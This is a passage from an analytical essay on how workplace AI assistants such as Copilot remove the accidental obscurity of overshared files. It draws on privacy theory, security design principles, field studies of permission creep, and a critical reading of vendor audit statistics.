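Hartzog and Selinger's essay was a prediction. When they wrote it, few people had Graph Search, they reported no case of harm, and their political example depended on a feature that did not yet exist. According to Facebook's *Expanding Graph Search Beta* (2013), tens of millions of people helped test the tool in the following months, and everyone using the site in US English had it by August 7. Facebook later returned to ordinary keyword search and in 2019 switched off much of what remained of Graph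 Search. It may have done so because few people used the feature, so the removal doesn't show that Hartzog and Selinger were right.

### Protection that nobody designed

Laws, prices and social norms all stop people from prying, and so does what Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls structure, the physical and technical barriers that make some actions harder. Some barriers are deliberate, such as a fence or encryption. Others are by-products of the technology of the time, and Surden calls these latent structural constraints.

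One of his examples is a court file that contains someone's social security number. A typical case can produce hundreds or thousands of documents. When they existed only on paper, a snoop had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through them. Someone could do this once, but doing it routinely for thousands of people was too much work. Legislators had little reason to ban such searches, because hardly anyone was making them. Then courts put searchable documents on public websites, which removed nearly all of that work.

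Surden builds on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined a right by other people's duties. Under this definition, a person has a right to be left alone in some respect if others have a duty not to interfere. Surden reasons that if interfering is so difficult or expensive that others reliably refrain, the person has something that works like a right, although no law grants it. When a new technology makes interfering easy and inexpensive, the person loses that protection, much as if a legislature had repealed a privacy law without a vote.

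The loss also tends to be sudden. A speed limit still deters some drivers if the police enforce it less, whereas a barrier that relies on effort or expense may stop nearly everyone until the task becomes easier or cheaper, and then almost nobody. Officials often notice the barrier only after it has gone, because they had no reason to think about it while it worked. For the same reason, Surden warns against reading the lack of a law as a decision to leave people unprotected.

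An open permission on a forgotten file deserves similar caution. Someone may once have clicked "public", but that does not show that the company considered how easy the file would be to find by searching and accepted the result. The setting did already give people access, but it is poor evidence of what anyone intended.

Employees and citizens are not necessarily entitled to have information remain as difficult to find as it once was. Surden leaves policymakers to decide which interests deserve protection, and notes that structural constraints also block harmless and useful activities. The effort of searching court files, for example, deterred historians as well as snoops. He therefore recommends identifying the unwanted behavior and restricting it, instead of trying to make everything difficult again.

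Delay makes that harder if people get used to what they have lost. *Privacy Nicks*, by Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, describes how people get used to small increases in surveillance, and how a law that protects only what people expect to be private then protects less and less. The paper is about cameras and facial recognition, but the same could happen in an office. After a few years with an assistant that answers almost anything, employees may stop expecting their old files to stay hard to find, and a manager may take that as consent.

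### Four factors and a forgotten spreadsheet

"Obscurity" is a vague word, and Hartzog and Stutzman tried to make it precise enough for judges to use. On their definition, information online is obscure if it lacks one or more of four factors that people need to discover or understand it:

- **Search visibility:** people can find the information by searching.
- **Unprotected access:** no password, privacy setting or similar barrier restricts who can open it.
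- **Identification:** it is clearly linked to a particular person.
- **Clarity:** people other than the intended readers can understand it.

The more of these factors are present, the less obscure the information is. Hartzog and Stutzman deliberately gave the factors no fixed weights. They wanted courts to stop treating everything without a password as public. A California court had done this with a woman's unflattering poem about her hometown, which she posted on MySpace and a newspaper then published. The court gave weight to her failure to restrict access, but did not consider whether search engines could find the poem or whether she had used her real name.

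The factors also help show what an assistant changes. Suppose a personnel analyst saved a spreadsheet called "FY19 comp review" on a public SharePoint site in 2019 and then left the company. It lists each employee by staff number and has a column headed "TCC", for total cash compensation. The word "salary" doesn't appear in it. A separate staff directory, also open to everyone, matches staff numbers to names.

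| Factor | Before the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Search visibility | Indexed, but a search for "salary" misses it | A question about pay may find it by meaning |
| Unprotected access | Open to all staff | Open to all staff |
| Identification | Staff numbers only, which a reader must look up | The assistant may match numbers to names |
| Clarity | Unexplained abbreviations | The assistant may explain them, rightly or wrongly |

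Only access, the factor Microsoft's defense is about, stays the same. The other three can change without anyone editing the file or its permissions. How far they change depends on what the assistant retrieves. If it finds the spreadsheet but not the directory, the staff numbers still hide most of the names.

The example also exposes a weakness in the framework. One question Hartzog and Stutzman wanted judges to ask is whether search engines could find the information. Here the answer is yes both before and after the assistant arrived, because the old search engine would have found the spreadsheet for anyone who typed "comp review". The assistant changed how much a person has to know to find it. Hartzog and Stutzman suggested that the number and complexity of search terms might matter, "perhaps to a lesser degree", and left the point for future research. With an assistant, they may matter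 more than anything else about search.

Identification and clarity also help account for how much people learn from a file, whereas the model of expected readers covers only how many people find it. Before the assistant, an employee who stumbled on the spreadsheet might have closed it without realizing what it was, but with the assistant the same employee could learn a named colleague's pay. The figure might also be out of date, since the file is from 2019, and the colleague would have no chance to correct it.

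If the analyst had used full names and a column headed "salary", ordinary search would have found the file easily and the assistant would have added much less exposure. An assistant probably increases exposure most for files that are cryptic and badly labeled. A company is also likely to miss these files when it searches for sensitive words before a launch.

These points don't justify leaving the spreadsheet where it is. Hartzog and Stutzman wrote that obscurity suits mildly sensitive information, but that information likely to cause serious and irreparable harm if found needs stronger protection, such as confidentiality.

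### Adding friction on purpose

Friction can protect people by accident, but engineers can also add it deliberately. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes systems that waste time or effort to serve some other value. The stock exchange IEX sends all electronic trades through 38 miles of coiled fiber-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds and removes the fastest traders' advantage. An iPhone makes its user wait after several wrong passcode guesses, from 15 minutes at the seventh to an hour at the ninth.

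Ohm and Frankle present their idea as a way to carry out what Surden had only suggested. They find obscurity awkward for regulators to use because a file either has a password or doesn't, with a huge gap between the two, whereas a delay can be any length. Their main proposal, a "server on Mars", would make facial recognition services for the public wait about four minutes before naming the person in a photo. A stalker on the street would lose the chance to use the name, while someone sorting holiday pictures would hardly mind. To protect a person sitting in a bar, they suggest regulators might need a "server on Neptune", with a delay of eight hours.

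The delay works because the stalker is in more of a hurry than the person with the holiday pictures. With the salary spreadsheet, that difference disappears or even reverses, because a curious employee can wait four minutes, or until tomorrow, to find out what a colleague earns, while a payroll clerk with a deadline can't. The delay would not deter an AI agent working overnight at all.

A delay that grows with each request, like the iPhone's, would work better here. A clerk who looked up one person's pay would wait a second, while someone who looked up fifty people would wait for hours. But the delay would not stop an employee who wanted to look up only the manager's pay, and a single broad question might return the whole table.

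One clear advantage of deliberate friction over accidental friction is that someone is responsible for it. The designers know it exists, can measure it, and would notice if a new product removed it.

### Whether friction counts as security

Security engineers have traditionally distrusted protection that depends on nobody looking in the right place. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles that textbooks still teach. One of them, open design, is that a protection mechanism should not depend on keeping its design secret. Smith (2012), who reviewed how the principles had aged, connects it to a maxim of the mathematician Claude Shannon, "The enemy knows the system." Another principle is that people should have no access unless someone has specifically allowed it. A public site with forgotten files on it breaks this rule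 even if the files are hard to find.

The principle of open design concerns how a mechanism works, not where a document is, so it does not settle the matter by itself. Every secure system keeps some secrets, such as passwords and encryption keys. A defender of friction could say that the location of an obscure file is another such secret.

A file's location on a shared site is a bad secret, though. According to Smith, a later textbook by Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek advises designers to keep secrets few and easy to change, and Smith adds that they should be as unpredictable as possible. File locations meet none of these criteria. Every open file has its own location, colleagues may remember it, and the search index stores it to help people find the file. A company-wide SharePoint link is a better secret because the owner can revoke it.

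Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether effort could count as protection. Besides their eight principles, they discussed "work factor", the effort an attacker must spend to defeat a safeguard. The idea was familiar from physical security, where a thicker safe takes longer to drill, but they thought it applied only imperfectly to computers. Smith explains that attackers in the 1970s often broke in by finding a flaw, which did not seem to depend on systematic trial and error. A designer who calculated how long it would take to guess every password therefore learned little about an attacker who didn't need one.

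Most security specialists have since accepted the idea of work factor, which is the reason for longer passwords and larger encryption keys. Search friction, which some people defend as a protection, is also a kind of work, but its margin is much smaller. Guessing an encryption key of *n* bits takes about 2^(*n*−1) attempts on average, so each added bit doubles the work. Suppose an assistant cuts the time to find a file from two hours to ten seconds, a factor of 720, or roughly 2^9.5. If an attacker's computer became faster by the same factor, a 128-bit key would still be about as hard to guess as a 118-bit key had been before, which is far out of reach.

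Saltzer and Schroeder evidently thought one form of friction was useful. The glossary of their 1975 paper defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting permitted access to an object. They explain that the rule discourages abuse by creating an opportunity for human judgment about whether the access is needed. A records clerk who asks why a visitor wants a file does something similar. Digitizing court records removed both the clerk and the trip to the courthouse, and Copilot also summarizes documents without requiring the user to give a reason.

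The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Hartzog and Selinger concede that obscurity fails against a determined searcher, the case security engineers care about most. Engineers who call friction worthless usually have an attacker in mind, but most employees are not attackers, and two hours of searching is enough to stop someone who is only mildly curious. Companies could benefit from friction because it reduced how many people read overshared files. But it was not a control, and they had no good reason to rely on it, because nobody had set its level or checked that it was working, and it slowed down a payroll clerk as much as a snoop.

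### Citizens' records and company files

The legal theories were written for citizens facing the state, the press or millions of strangers, and they apply less strongly inside a company. Courts keep criminal records open so the public can see how the justice system treats people. Closing them would protect defendants like Medico but limit that scrutiny, so practical obscurity offered a compromise. A company that finds its salary file on a public site can usually restrict it to the payroll team without losing anything of value, so it has little reason to settle for keeping the file hard to find.

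The company can also choose who reads a document. In SharePoint, it can give a payroll clerk access and refuse the clerk's neighbor. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency that releases a record to one person must in effect release it to everyone, which is partly why Stevens was so reluctant to release any. Employees have usually signed contracts, and the company can log what they read and dismiss them for misusing it. A stranger who looks up an arrest record faces far fewer consequences. In Surden's terms, law and norms still restrain employees after the structural barrier has gone.

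Colleagues can do more harm than strangers in other ways, however. Few members of the public would care what a particular accountant earns, but the person at the next desk might care a great deal. Hartzog and Stutzman observe that people often want to hide information from certain people rather than from everyone. They base their definition on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as contextual integrity, under which a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. In most companies, those norms allow the payroll office to share an employee's pay with their manager but not with a teammate.

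It also matters whose secret it is. If an assistant reveals an unannounced product, the company is harmed by a permission it set itself and could have corrected. Few people would call that a loss of privacy, although Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary applies the word to organizations as well as individuals. The salary spreadsheet exposes the employees listed in it, who did not choose the permission and probably don't know the file exists. Their position is much closer to Medico's. They were protected by the difficulty of finding the file, which they never agreed to rely on, and they can't correct the permission themselves.

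The comparison is strongest when every permission is correct. The Norwegian university that tested Copilot worried about an official who may read two job applications by the same person but must judge them separately. The Supreme Court's reasoning about rap sheets fits this case well, because each document is where it should be and the harm comes from combining them. But the court could protect Medico by telling the FBI to withhold an existing file. An assistant writes its summary only when the official asks, using documents the official needs for the job, so there is no existing file to withhold.

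## How file permissions at work grow too broad

Access to sensitive files usually builds up over years, through changes that each solve a real problem. Few employees decide to open a sensitive file to hundreds of colleagues. Most of the field research on this dates from 2009 to 2013, long before workplace assistants, but it covers the shared folders, groups and SharePoint sites that assistants now search.

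### One folder over five years

Ruth, a hypothetical logistics manager at a company of 5,000 people, creates a SharePoint folder for a plan to merge two warehouses. She limits access to the eight people on the project.

In the second year, staff from IT, finance and maintenance join the project for a few weeks at a time. Each newcomer has to ask Ruth for access, and twice the work stops because she is on vacation. So she gives access to an existing group called Operations Projects, whose 60 members include everyone she is likely to need. The folder contains floor plans and suppliers' quotes, so the risk is low.

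In the third year, the company merges its operations and customer service departments. IT adds the customer service staff to the old operations groups so that nobody is locked out on the first morning. These groups have access to thousands of folders, including Ruth's, which is now open to 900 people. IT has no time to check every folder.

Ruth leaves in the fourth year. The company keeps the folder because auditors may ask for the quotes. Her successor becomes the owner of the site but never opens the folder. New hires join the group automatically, which brings it to 950 people.

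In the fifth year, the company revives the plan. Six planners need to know which warehouse workers can't lift heavy loads, so a human resources adviser lists 43 workers and their medical conditions. The adviser saves the list in a new subfolder next to the other project files, on a site called Logistics. The subfolder inherits its permissions from Ruth's folder, so all 950 people can open the list.

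At the rates assumed earlier, the expected number of readers is about 0.5 with ordinary search and 57 with an assistant. With ordinary search, the company would probably never learn of the mistake.

### Ten years of settings at one company

*How users use access control* (Smetters and Good, 2009) examines how people set permissions in practice. Earlier researchers had mostly asked people about their habits, but Smetters and Good mined more than ten years of access settings from a medium-sized corporation's document-sharing systems.

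"How Users Use Access Control" found that users rarely needed to change their access settings, but the settings they did create were quite complex. Users also belonged to more access groups and mailing lists than people had reported in previous studies. If employees underestimate how many groups they are in, they probably also underestimate how many files they can open. Similarly, the owner of a file can't tell from a group's name who its members are.

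The finding that people rarely change settings is harder to interpret. A setting may stay the same for years because it is right or because everyone has forgotten it. Access can also change greatly while the settings stay the same. Ruth changed her folder's permissions only once after creating it, in the second year. The number of people who could open it later rose from 60 to 950 because other people changed the group.

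Smetters and Good also looked at where users made errors and thought that a few simple patterns might replace much of the complexity. They studied only one company and hoped to compare it with others.

Owners may miss a permission mistake even when they are looking at the file. In *Studying Access-Control Usability in the Lab*, Vaniea, Bauer and colleagues (2012) asked 26 people to tidy up online photo albums that contained misspelled titles, rotated photos and wrong permissions. Although the participants soon guessed that they were supposed to find errors, only 67 percent noticed any permission error without a prompt, and nobody noticed all of them. They corrected 86 percent of the title errors. The researchers stopped the study early because of problems with its design, and it tested photo albums rather than workplace files. But employees with deadlines have less reason to check permissions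 than volunteers who are looking for mistakes.

### The people who change the settings

In the invented company, Ruth knew what the folder was for, but the IT department changed the group. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues (2009) interviewed 13 people who manage access at two universities and three nonprofit organizations. They found a similar split between policy makers, who decide who should have access, and policy implementers, who change the settings. The makers often can't see the current settings, and the implementers often don't know when or why a setting should change.

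Six implementers described staff changes that nobody had told them about. One, whom the researchers call Fred, managed the file system of a university department. When someone asked him for access to a folder, he looked up its owner in the system and told the person to get the owner's approval. Fairly often, the owner had left the university, and Fred had to ask an administrative assistant who the new owner was.

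Another, Ralf, ran the network of a nonprofit with about 1,200 employees. He gave each employee a private folder and each project group a shared one. When two people wanted a folder that the rest of their group couldn't see, Ralf would set one up, but he told them he didn't want to do it five times. Each exception was one more thing for him to remember, and the organization had no documentation more complete than his memory. His reluctance encouraged people to keep their files where the whole group could read them.

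Job changes within an organization are easier to miss than departures, because the person still needs an account. Bauer and colleagues give the extreme example of Société Générale, a bank that reported a $7.2 billion trading loss in 2008. The trader responsible had previously worked in compliance, monitoring trades, and the bank had not removed his access rights from that job.

Checking access lists can catch such mistakes, but people put it off. Two administrators who regularly received lists of who could enter their rooms reviewed them only once or twice a year, and occasionally found someone who shouldn't have been listed.

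Much of this research was about doors, and only three of the 11 interviews concerned file systems. The account of departed owners comes from one administrator at one university. The researchers found their interviewees through existing contacts, and the sample included no for-profit companies or very large organizations. Sinclair (2013) partly fills that gap in *Access Control In and For the Real World* with two qualitative studies of 52 people at four companies in finance, software and healthcare, and calls current practice "dysfunctional at best".

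### How employees get around access rules

Administrators don't see the whole problem, because employees who lack access sometimes find another way to get the file. Bartsch (2012), in *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational*, analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a European multinational. The interviews covered security rules in general, but 75 of the employees mentioned a problem with access. Bartsch coded 540 quotations for each problem's causes and consequences.

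Employees mentioned 40 times that missing permissions got in the way of their work, although 26 of these mentions were about blocked websites. They mentioned excess permissions 16 times. Employees who can't open a file notice immediately and ask for access, but those who can open too many files have no reason to complain and may not know they have the access. Administrators who respond to complaints will therefore widen access more often than they narrow it.

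The company's procedures for changing permissions were slow, and employees often didn't know whom to ask. One said that getting access could take months, so people used somebody else's account. Bartsch counted 58 mentions of ways around the rules. Of these, 21 were about sharing passwords and 12 were about sending files by other means, such as email or CD. Only one was about moving a document to a public folder so that a colleague could open it. The interviews are therefore good evidence that strict rules lead people to share passwords, but weak evidence that strict rules lead directly to oversharing.

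People who approved requests had little guidance, and employees mentioned 17 times that someone had decided without thinking through the consequences. One group had given the job to whoever was best with computers. Approving a request pleases a colleague immediately, and any harm usually comes later and affects someone else. Refusing could be unpleasant, and one approver recalled being asked, "Why are you so difficult".

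Bartsch compared two systems at the company that had different rules for granting access. To get into a shared folder, an employee filled in a form that both a line manager and the person responsible for the folder had to approve. For a SharePoint site, the employee clicked a link that emailed the person in charge of the site, who decided alone. Problems with procedures came up more often for shared folders (59 times, compared with 29 for SharePoint), while problems with the quality of decisions came up more often for SharePoint (23 times, compared with 9 for shared folders). One employee worried that an untrained user could "give access to everything easily through a couple of clicks in SharePoint".

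The company planned to replace its shared folders with SharePoint, which would make decisions about file access faster but more careless. This was probably a reasonable trade at the time, because slow decisions took up working hours every week, while few people would ever find a file that a careless decision had left open. An AI assistant makes careless decisions more harmful because its search can turn up those files.

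These counts are only a rough guide. Bartsch warns that they are not representative, partly because the interviewees may have selected themselves, and the comparison doesn't adjust for how many people used each system. Employees may also have been reluctant to admit breaking rules, which would make the number of workarounds too low.

In *How Users Bypass Access Control*, Bartsch and Sasse (2012) recommend simpler procedures for changing permissions. They also want companies to give guidance on breaking the rules, including on password sharing, since people will do it anyway. That second recommendation is worse advice now, because someone who borrows a password to open one file also gets an assistant that can search the lender's email and documents.

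### The case for easy sharing

In *Laissez-faire File Sharing* (2009), Johnson, Bellovin and colleagues argue that strict central control can make a company less secure. If the official system prevents employees from sharing a file, they will share it by email attachment, USB stick or borrowed password. The company can then no longer back up the file, see who has read it or withdraw access.

The paper compares this to a planned economy, where rules that stop people from trading create a black market. It borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that the people on the spot know things a central planner can't. In an office, the person who wrote a document usually knows who needs it better than the IT department does.

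Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 55 of 56 employees at a research laboratory said they shared files most often by email. They also cite *Ad-hoc Guesting*, in which Dalal, Nelson and colleagues studied ten people whose workdays were full of exceptions to routine. These people often bypassed the secure system when they needed to share with another department, bring in a consultant or give someone access for a short time. Ruth had similar reasons for adding the group in the second year.

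The survey and the study by Dalal and colleagues both came from the Palo Alto Research Center, so this evidence is narrower than it looks. People also email attachments for convenience, even when they could use a shared folder. Bartsch's interviews are better support because they come from an unrelated company and record why people broke the rules. But Bartsch also found that employees mostly complied and felt uneasy when they didn't, so Johnson and colleagues seem to go too far in calling workarounds inevitable.

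Broad access has benefits besides preventing workarounds. An employee can cover for a sick colleague without waiting for an administrator, and a new project team can find out that someone has already collected quotes from suppliers. People can't request a document they don't know exists, so a company that grants access only on request misses some of these discoveries. The 9/11 Commission criticized American intelligence agencies for assuming that the risk of accidental disclosure outweighed the benefits of wider sharing. An assistant also increases these benefits.

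Johnson and colleagues want the owner of a file to decide who has access, and to be able to grant it easily. They don't argue that everyone should be able to open everything. They say this approach might even narrow permissions, because owners could keep a file to themselves at first if adding people later took no work.

To try this, they built Slackcess Control, an extension for Microsoft's email program, Outlook. When someone emailed a link to a file on a shared Windows folder, the extension checked whether the recipients could open it. If some couldn't, it displayed a warning and offered to give those recipients access. It often ran into limits that administrators had set, and the paper doesn't report whether its users ended up with narrower permissions.

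There is some evidence that people set tighter permissions when they can change the rules themselves. In an earlier experiment, Bauer and other researchers gave people who controlled access to rooms a flexible system that let them do this, and the resulting rules were less permissive than those they had used with physical keys. Bartsch's SharePoint findings are less encouraging, possibly because the person in charge of a SharePoint site often decides about other people's files, while the people in the experiment were managing their own rooms.

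### Which remedies still work with an assistant

Johnson and colleagues worried mainly about files leaving the approved system, but with an AI assistant, the files that stay in it can be the larger problem. The human resources adviser followed good practice by saving the medical list to the shared site, which exposed it to 950 people. If the adviser had emailed it to the six planners instead, only those seven people's AI assistants could have found it. Email still has the faults that Johnson and colleagues describe, since a planner could forward the list and the company couldn't take it back. But an employee who is worried about what colleagues might find with an assistant now has a sensible reason to prefer an attachment.

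Making it easy to add people by name would still work and probably help most. If a program like Slackcess Control had offered to add each newcomer when Ruth emailed them a link, she wouldn't have needed the group of 60. After five years, the folder might have been open to 25 named people. Some would have moved to other work and no longer needed access, but at the assistant's rates the expected number of readers would be 1.5 instead of 57.

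Another of their requirements is that an owner who shares a file with a group should be able to limit access to the group's current members. Otherwise, whoever manages the group can later let in people the owner never considered. With this option, the reorganization in the third year would have added nobody to Ruth's folder. However, someone would have to add new colleagues by hand, which is the chore Ruth used a group to avoid.

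A useful warning would have to appear when someone saves a file. Slackcess Control acted when someone sent a link, but the adviser didn't send or share anything in the fifth year. The warning would say that 950 people can open the folder, because "Operations Projects" sounds like a small team.

Johnson and colleagues also want owners to see who has access to a file and who has changed it. An owner can use a history of changes to undo a bad edit, but people who have read about a colleague's medical condition will still know about it. A log of who opened the list would still help the company investigate. A manager could speak to one or two readers, but with 57, the condition may be common knowledge in the warehouse before anyone checks the log.

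All of these remedies depend on an owner who knows what is in the folder. Ruth's successor could change the permissions but had no reason to look at them. Periodic permission reviews have the same weakness, because the question would go to someone who has never opened the folder. Hayek's argument no longer applies either, since nobody on the spot has the knowledge that the central planner lacks. For such folders, a central rule that closes access after a long period without use may be better than waiting for an owner to decide.

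## Audits of how much employees can open and how little they use

A company can audit permissions to find folders like Ruth's that no owner is likely to notice. Several security companies sell software for these audits and publish combined results from their customers. Articles about Copilot often repeat those figures, sometimes misdating or misinterpreting them.

### How an audit works

An auditor of Ruth's site would start by listing its permissions. The software follows the inheritance from the subfolder with the medical list up to Ruth's folder, where it finds an entry for the Operations Projects group. It then replaces that entry with the names of the group's 950 members. Finn (2026) points out in *How Much of Your Sensitive Data Is Over-Permissioned?* that people can also get access directly, through a sharing link or as outside guests. The auditor has to combine all these routes to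 find out who can open a single file.

Next, the software looks for sensitive files. It may search for patterns such as social security numbers, or use a language model to recognize a contract or a medical record. Mistakes here affect every later figure. If the software doesn't recognize the adviser's list as medical data, the audit will treat the folder as harmless.

Finally, the auditor compares access with the logs. If only the six planners and the adviser opened the list in the past 90 days, then 7 of the 950 people with access used it, or 0.7 percent. The other 943 should all lose access, but the auditor can't tell that from the log alone, because a planner who was on leave for those 90 days would look the same as a customer service employee who has never heard of the warehouse plan.

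An audit gives the customer a list of problems to fix. A sample report from Varonis, a data-security company, covers a customer's records in Salesforce, a system for managing sales. The problems it lists include 332 users who can export the data and 88 high-risk users who can open every record without a second login check.

### The Oso and Cyera report

In March 2026, Oso and Cyera published the *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, a joint study of 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Over 90 days, the workers used 4 percent of their permissions and touched 9 percent of the sensitive data they could reach. Oso sells software that limits what AI agents can do, and Cyera sells software that finds and protects sensitive data.

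That averages 1,500 permissions per worker, of which workers used about 60, or 4 percent. But few workers may look like this average. Oso also reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything, and that those who did used 17 percent of their permissions. Multiplying these two figures gives 0.7 percent, which doesn't match the overall 4 percent.

The figures can still be consistent if a few applications are much busier than most. For the total to reach 4 percent, active users would need to hold about 24 percent of all permissions. If every worker held 1,500 permissions, about a quarter of them would have used 255 each and the rest would have used none. Most of the unused access would belong to idle accounts, which a company can close without deciding who needs which file. Oso gives no breakdown that would confirm this.

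A few very large values can also inflate an average. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are programs that run on a cloud provider's machines only when needed. Developers had granted them an average of 683 permissions each, but the median was 9. Some developers had used wildcards, rules that grant a whole class of permissions at once. Oso doesn't give a median, so a typical worker may have far fewer than 1,500 permissions.

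The share of permissions used also depends on what Oso counts as a permission. An early version of the report defined one as a combination of an action and a type of resource, such as "view opportunities" in a sales system. In one of its examples, a sales operations manager has eight permissions, including viewing, editing, deleting and exporting opportunities. In 90 days she views 15 of the 500 opportunities and edits 3, so she has used two of her eight permissions, or 25 percent, but viewed only 3 percent of the records.

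The 4 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how many documents an assistant could draw on. An employee who can read a million SharePoint files counts as fully using that permission after opening one of them. An unused right to create custom reports counts as dormant access, even though it may not expose any document.

The 9 percent figure is more relevant because it counts records, but it is unclear whether it measures use by each person or by a whole group. In another of Oso's examples, a customer service team of 200 can open 50,000 customer records, and 150 of its members open 4,000 different records between them. Oso counts the other 92 percent as untouched. But if no two people opened the same record, the average active member opened only about 27, or 0.05 percent. If Oso analyzed its real data the same way, its estimate that workers have ten times the access they need could be far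 too low for individual workers. The estimate also assumes that people need only what they opened.

### Who was in the sample

Oso acknowledges that the data comes from companies that already invest in access management tools. The early version drew on Oso's own customers and described the 2.4 million as "end users across production applications". Its definition of a user included services and AI agents as well as people. An end user could also be a customer of the company that runs the application. The final report calls all 2.4 million "workers" without explaining whether Oso removed users who were not workers.

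Some of the report's other findings come from a separate data set. Pearl's *Are Your Salesforce Permissions Protecting You* (2025) had already published Cyera's analysis of Salesforce customers, without giving a sample size. In that analysis, over 80 percent of access came from profiles, which are fixed bundles of permissions, and a quarter of users relied on profiles alone. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), the press release for the joint study, presents the 80 percent figure as a finding about "SaaS access", which covers online business software in general.

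Neither company reports whether the figure for sensitive data comes from the same people as the figure for permissions, so combining the two would be a mistake. For example, the workers with the most unused permissions may not be the ones who can reach the most sensitive records.

The press release calls the study the first empirical measurement of how employees use their access at work. Microsoft had already published similar figures for cloud infrastructure, the rented servers and storage on which companies run their software. Its *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* put unused permissions at 95 percent. The *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* found that people and programs used only 1 percent of the permissions they had been granted, and the *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* found 2 percent. Oso's result was therefore not much of a surprise, although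 Microsoft's figures are weak evidence about office workers because programs outnumbered people ten to one in the 2023 data.

The share of permissions people use also depends on how many exist. Microsoft counted over 40,000 in its 2023 report and 51,000 in the next. When a cloud provider adds a service, anyone with full rights automatically gets more permissions, so the share they use falls even if they work as before.

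### When unused access is not oversharing

An audit of use and an audit of oversharing can disagree about the same file. Take a salary file that only the payroll team is supposed to read:

| Person | Opened it in 90 days | Overshared |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk who needs it every month | Yes | No |
| Deputy who would need it if the clerk fell ill | No | No |
| Sales employee who could open it but never has | No | Yes |
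| Sales employee who found it and read it | Yes | Yes |

An audit of unused access would flag the deputy and the first sales employee, but not the second sales employee, who is the only person in the table who has read something they shouldn't have. If more employees snooped, the company's share of unused access would fall.

Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) claims that customers can revoke unused access "without anyone noticing". That is probably true of accounts nobody has opened for years. But a 90-day audit window has only about a one-in-four chance of catching a task done once a year. If someone needs a file only for the annual pay review, most audits would show their access as unused, and if it were revoked, they would notice at the next review.

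Unused access can be harmless, such as an accountant's access to the marketing team's font guide. Removing it lowers the percentage of unused access in an audit but doesn't protect anyone.

### Concentric AI's 16 percent

Concentric AI, another data-security company, comes closer to measuring oversharing because it judges individual files. Its *Data Risk Report Q1 2023* (2023) found that companies had overshared 16 percent of their business-critical data, an average of 802,000 files each. They had shared 83 percent of those files too widely inside the company and the rest with outsiders. The data is from the second half of 2022, before Copilot went on sale.

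The software assessed the sharing of 802,000 files without asking their owners who should read them. It sorts files into about 250 categories and compares how widely each file is shared with how widely similar ones are. If most supplier contracts are open only to the legal team and one is also open to engineers, the software flags that one. *Apples and Oranges* (2015) describes using the same idea to flag applications whose privileges are unusual among similar ones.

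This is a practical way to check millions of files, but it treats common practice as correct. If a company left all its salary files open to the whole staff, none would stand out. The software might also flag a contract that the engineers had helped negotiate and were meant to read. Concentric runs other checks, such as looking for anonymous links, but the report doesn't show how often owners agreed with the results.

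The sample of 500 million files would also have covered only about 33 companies, based on Concentric's average of 15.2 million files per company.

Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2023* (2024) raised the average to 1.1 million overshared records out of 6 million business-critical ones, or 18 percent, although the report gives the share as "over 15%". It also repeats the earlier count of 160,078 files shared with everyone, even though the sample had doubled. Some of its numbers may be left over from the previous edition.

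The latest edition, Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report 2H 2025*, does not update the 16 percent figure. It reports instead that 57 percent of the records shared across a whole organization contained sensitive information. This is a percentage of the shared records, not of all sensitive records. If a company has 100,000 sensitive records and shares 1,000 records with all staff, 570 of them sensitive, it scores 57 percent on this measure but has exposed only 0.57 percent of its sensitive records. Concentric confuses the two percentages when it writes that organizations in some industries shared more than half of their sensitive records with everyone.

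Concentric reports in the same edition that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per customer in six months, during just over 3,000 interactions with users. That would be nearly 1,000 records per interaction, more than any employee reads in an answer, so "accessed" must include records that Copilot didn't show to users, perhaps ones it processed in the background. Concentric also left out values below 1,000, assuming customers had already fixed those problems, which raised its averages.

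Stone (2025), in *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained*, presented the old 16 percent figure as Concentric's most recent finding, and *It only sees your slice* (2026), a guide for employees who use AI assistants, attributes it to a 2026 report. But the figure describes about three dozen companies in 2022, and nobody knows whether it fits offices that have since cleaned up their files for Copilot.

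### Varonis's 99 percent

Varonis' *2025 State of Data Security Report* (2025) found that 99 percent of 1,000 organizations had sensitive data exposed to AI tools. This figure isn't directly comparable to Concentric's 16 percent, which is a share of files. A single exposed file could be enough to put an organization in the 99 percent.

Large companies have so many files that almost all of them will have at least one exposure. If each sensitive file has a chance *p* of being exposed, independently of the others, a company with *n* sensitive files has at least one exposure with probability

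1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Concentric's average company had 5 million business-critical files in 2022. If one file in a million were exposed, a company of that size would have a 99.3 percent chance of having at least one exposed file. At Concentric's rate of 16 percent, a company would need only 27 files to reach 99 percent. The true probabilities are somewhat lower because exposed files cluster, as when one open folder exposes everything in it. Still, finding at least one exposed file at 99 percent of companies is compatible with almost any share of files being exposed.

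The report also doesn't define "exposed to AI tools". A salary file could count as exposed because a payroll clerk can ask Copilot about it, even if nobody has overshared it. Two more useful findings are that in 90 percent of the organizations, all employees could reach some sensitive files through Copilot, and that the average organization had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to everyone. But readers can't tell what share that is without the total number of sensitive folders.

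Varonis confused the share of organizations with the share of data in its own publicity. According to its report, 90 percent of organizations have exposed sensitive cloud data. Its press release, *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb for Your Data* (2025), instead states that 90 percent of sensitive cloud data is open to AI tools, which is a far more alarming claim.

Varonis' *47% of Organizations Had at Least 1,000 Sensitive Files* (2017) drew on 80 assessments from 2016. It found that 47 percent of organizations had at least 1,000 sensitive files open to every employee, and that 20 percent of folders were open to all staff. A threshold of 1,000 files is more informative than a threshold of one, because an organization can't reach it by mistakenly sharing a single file.

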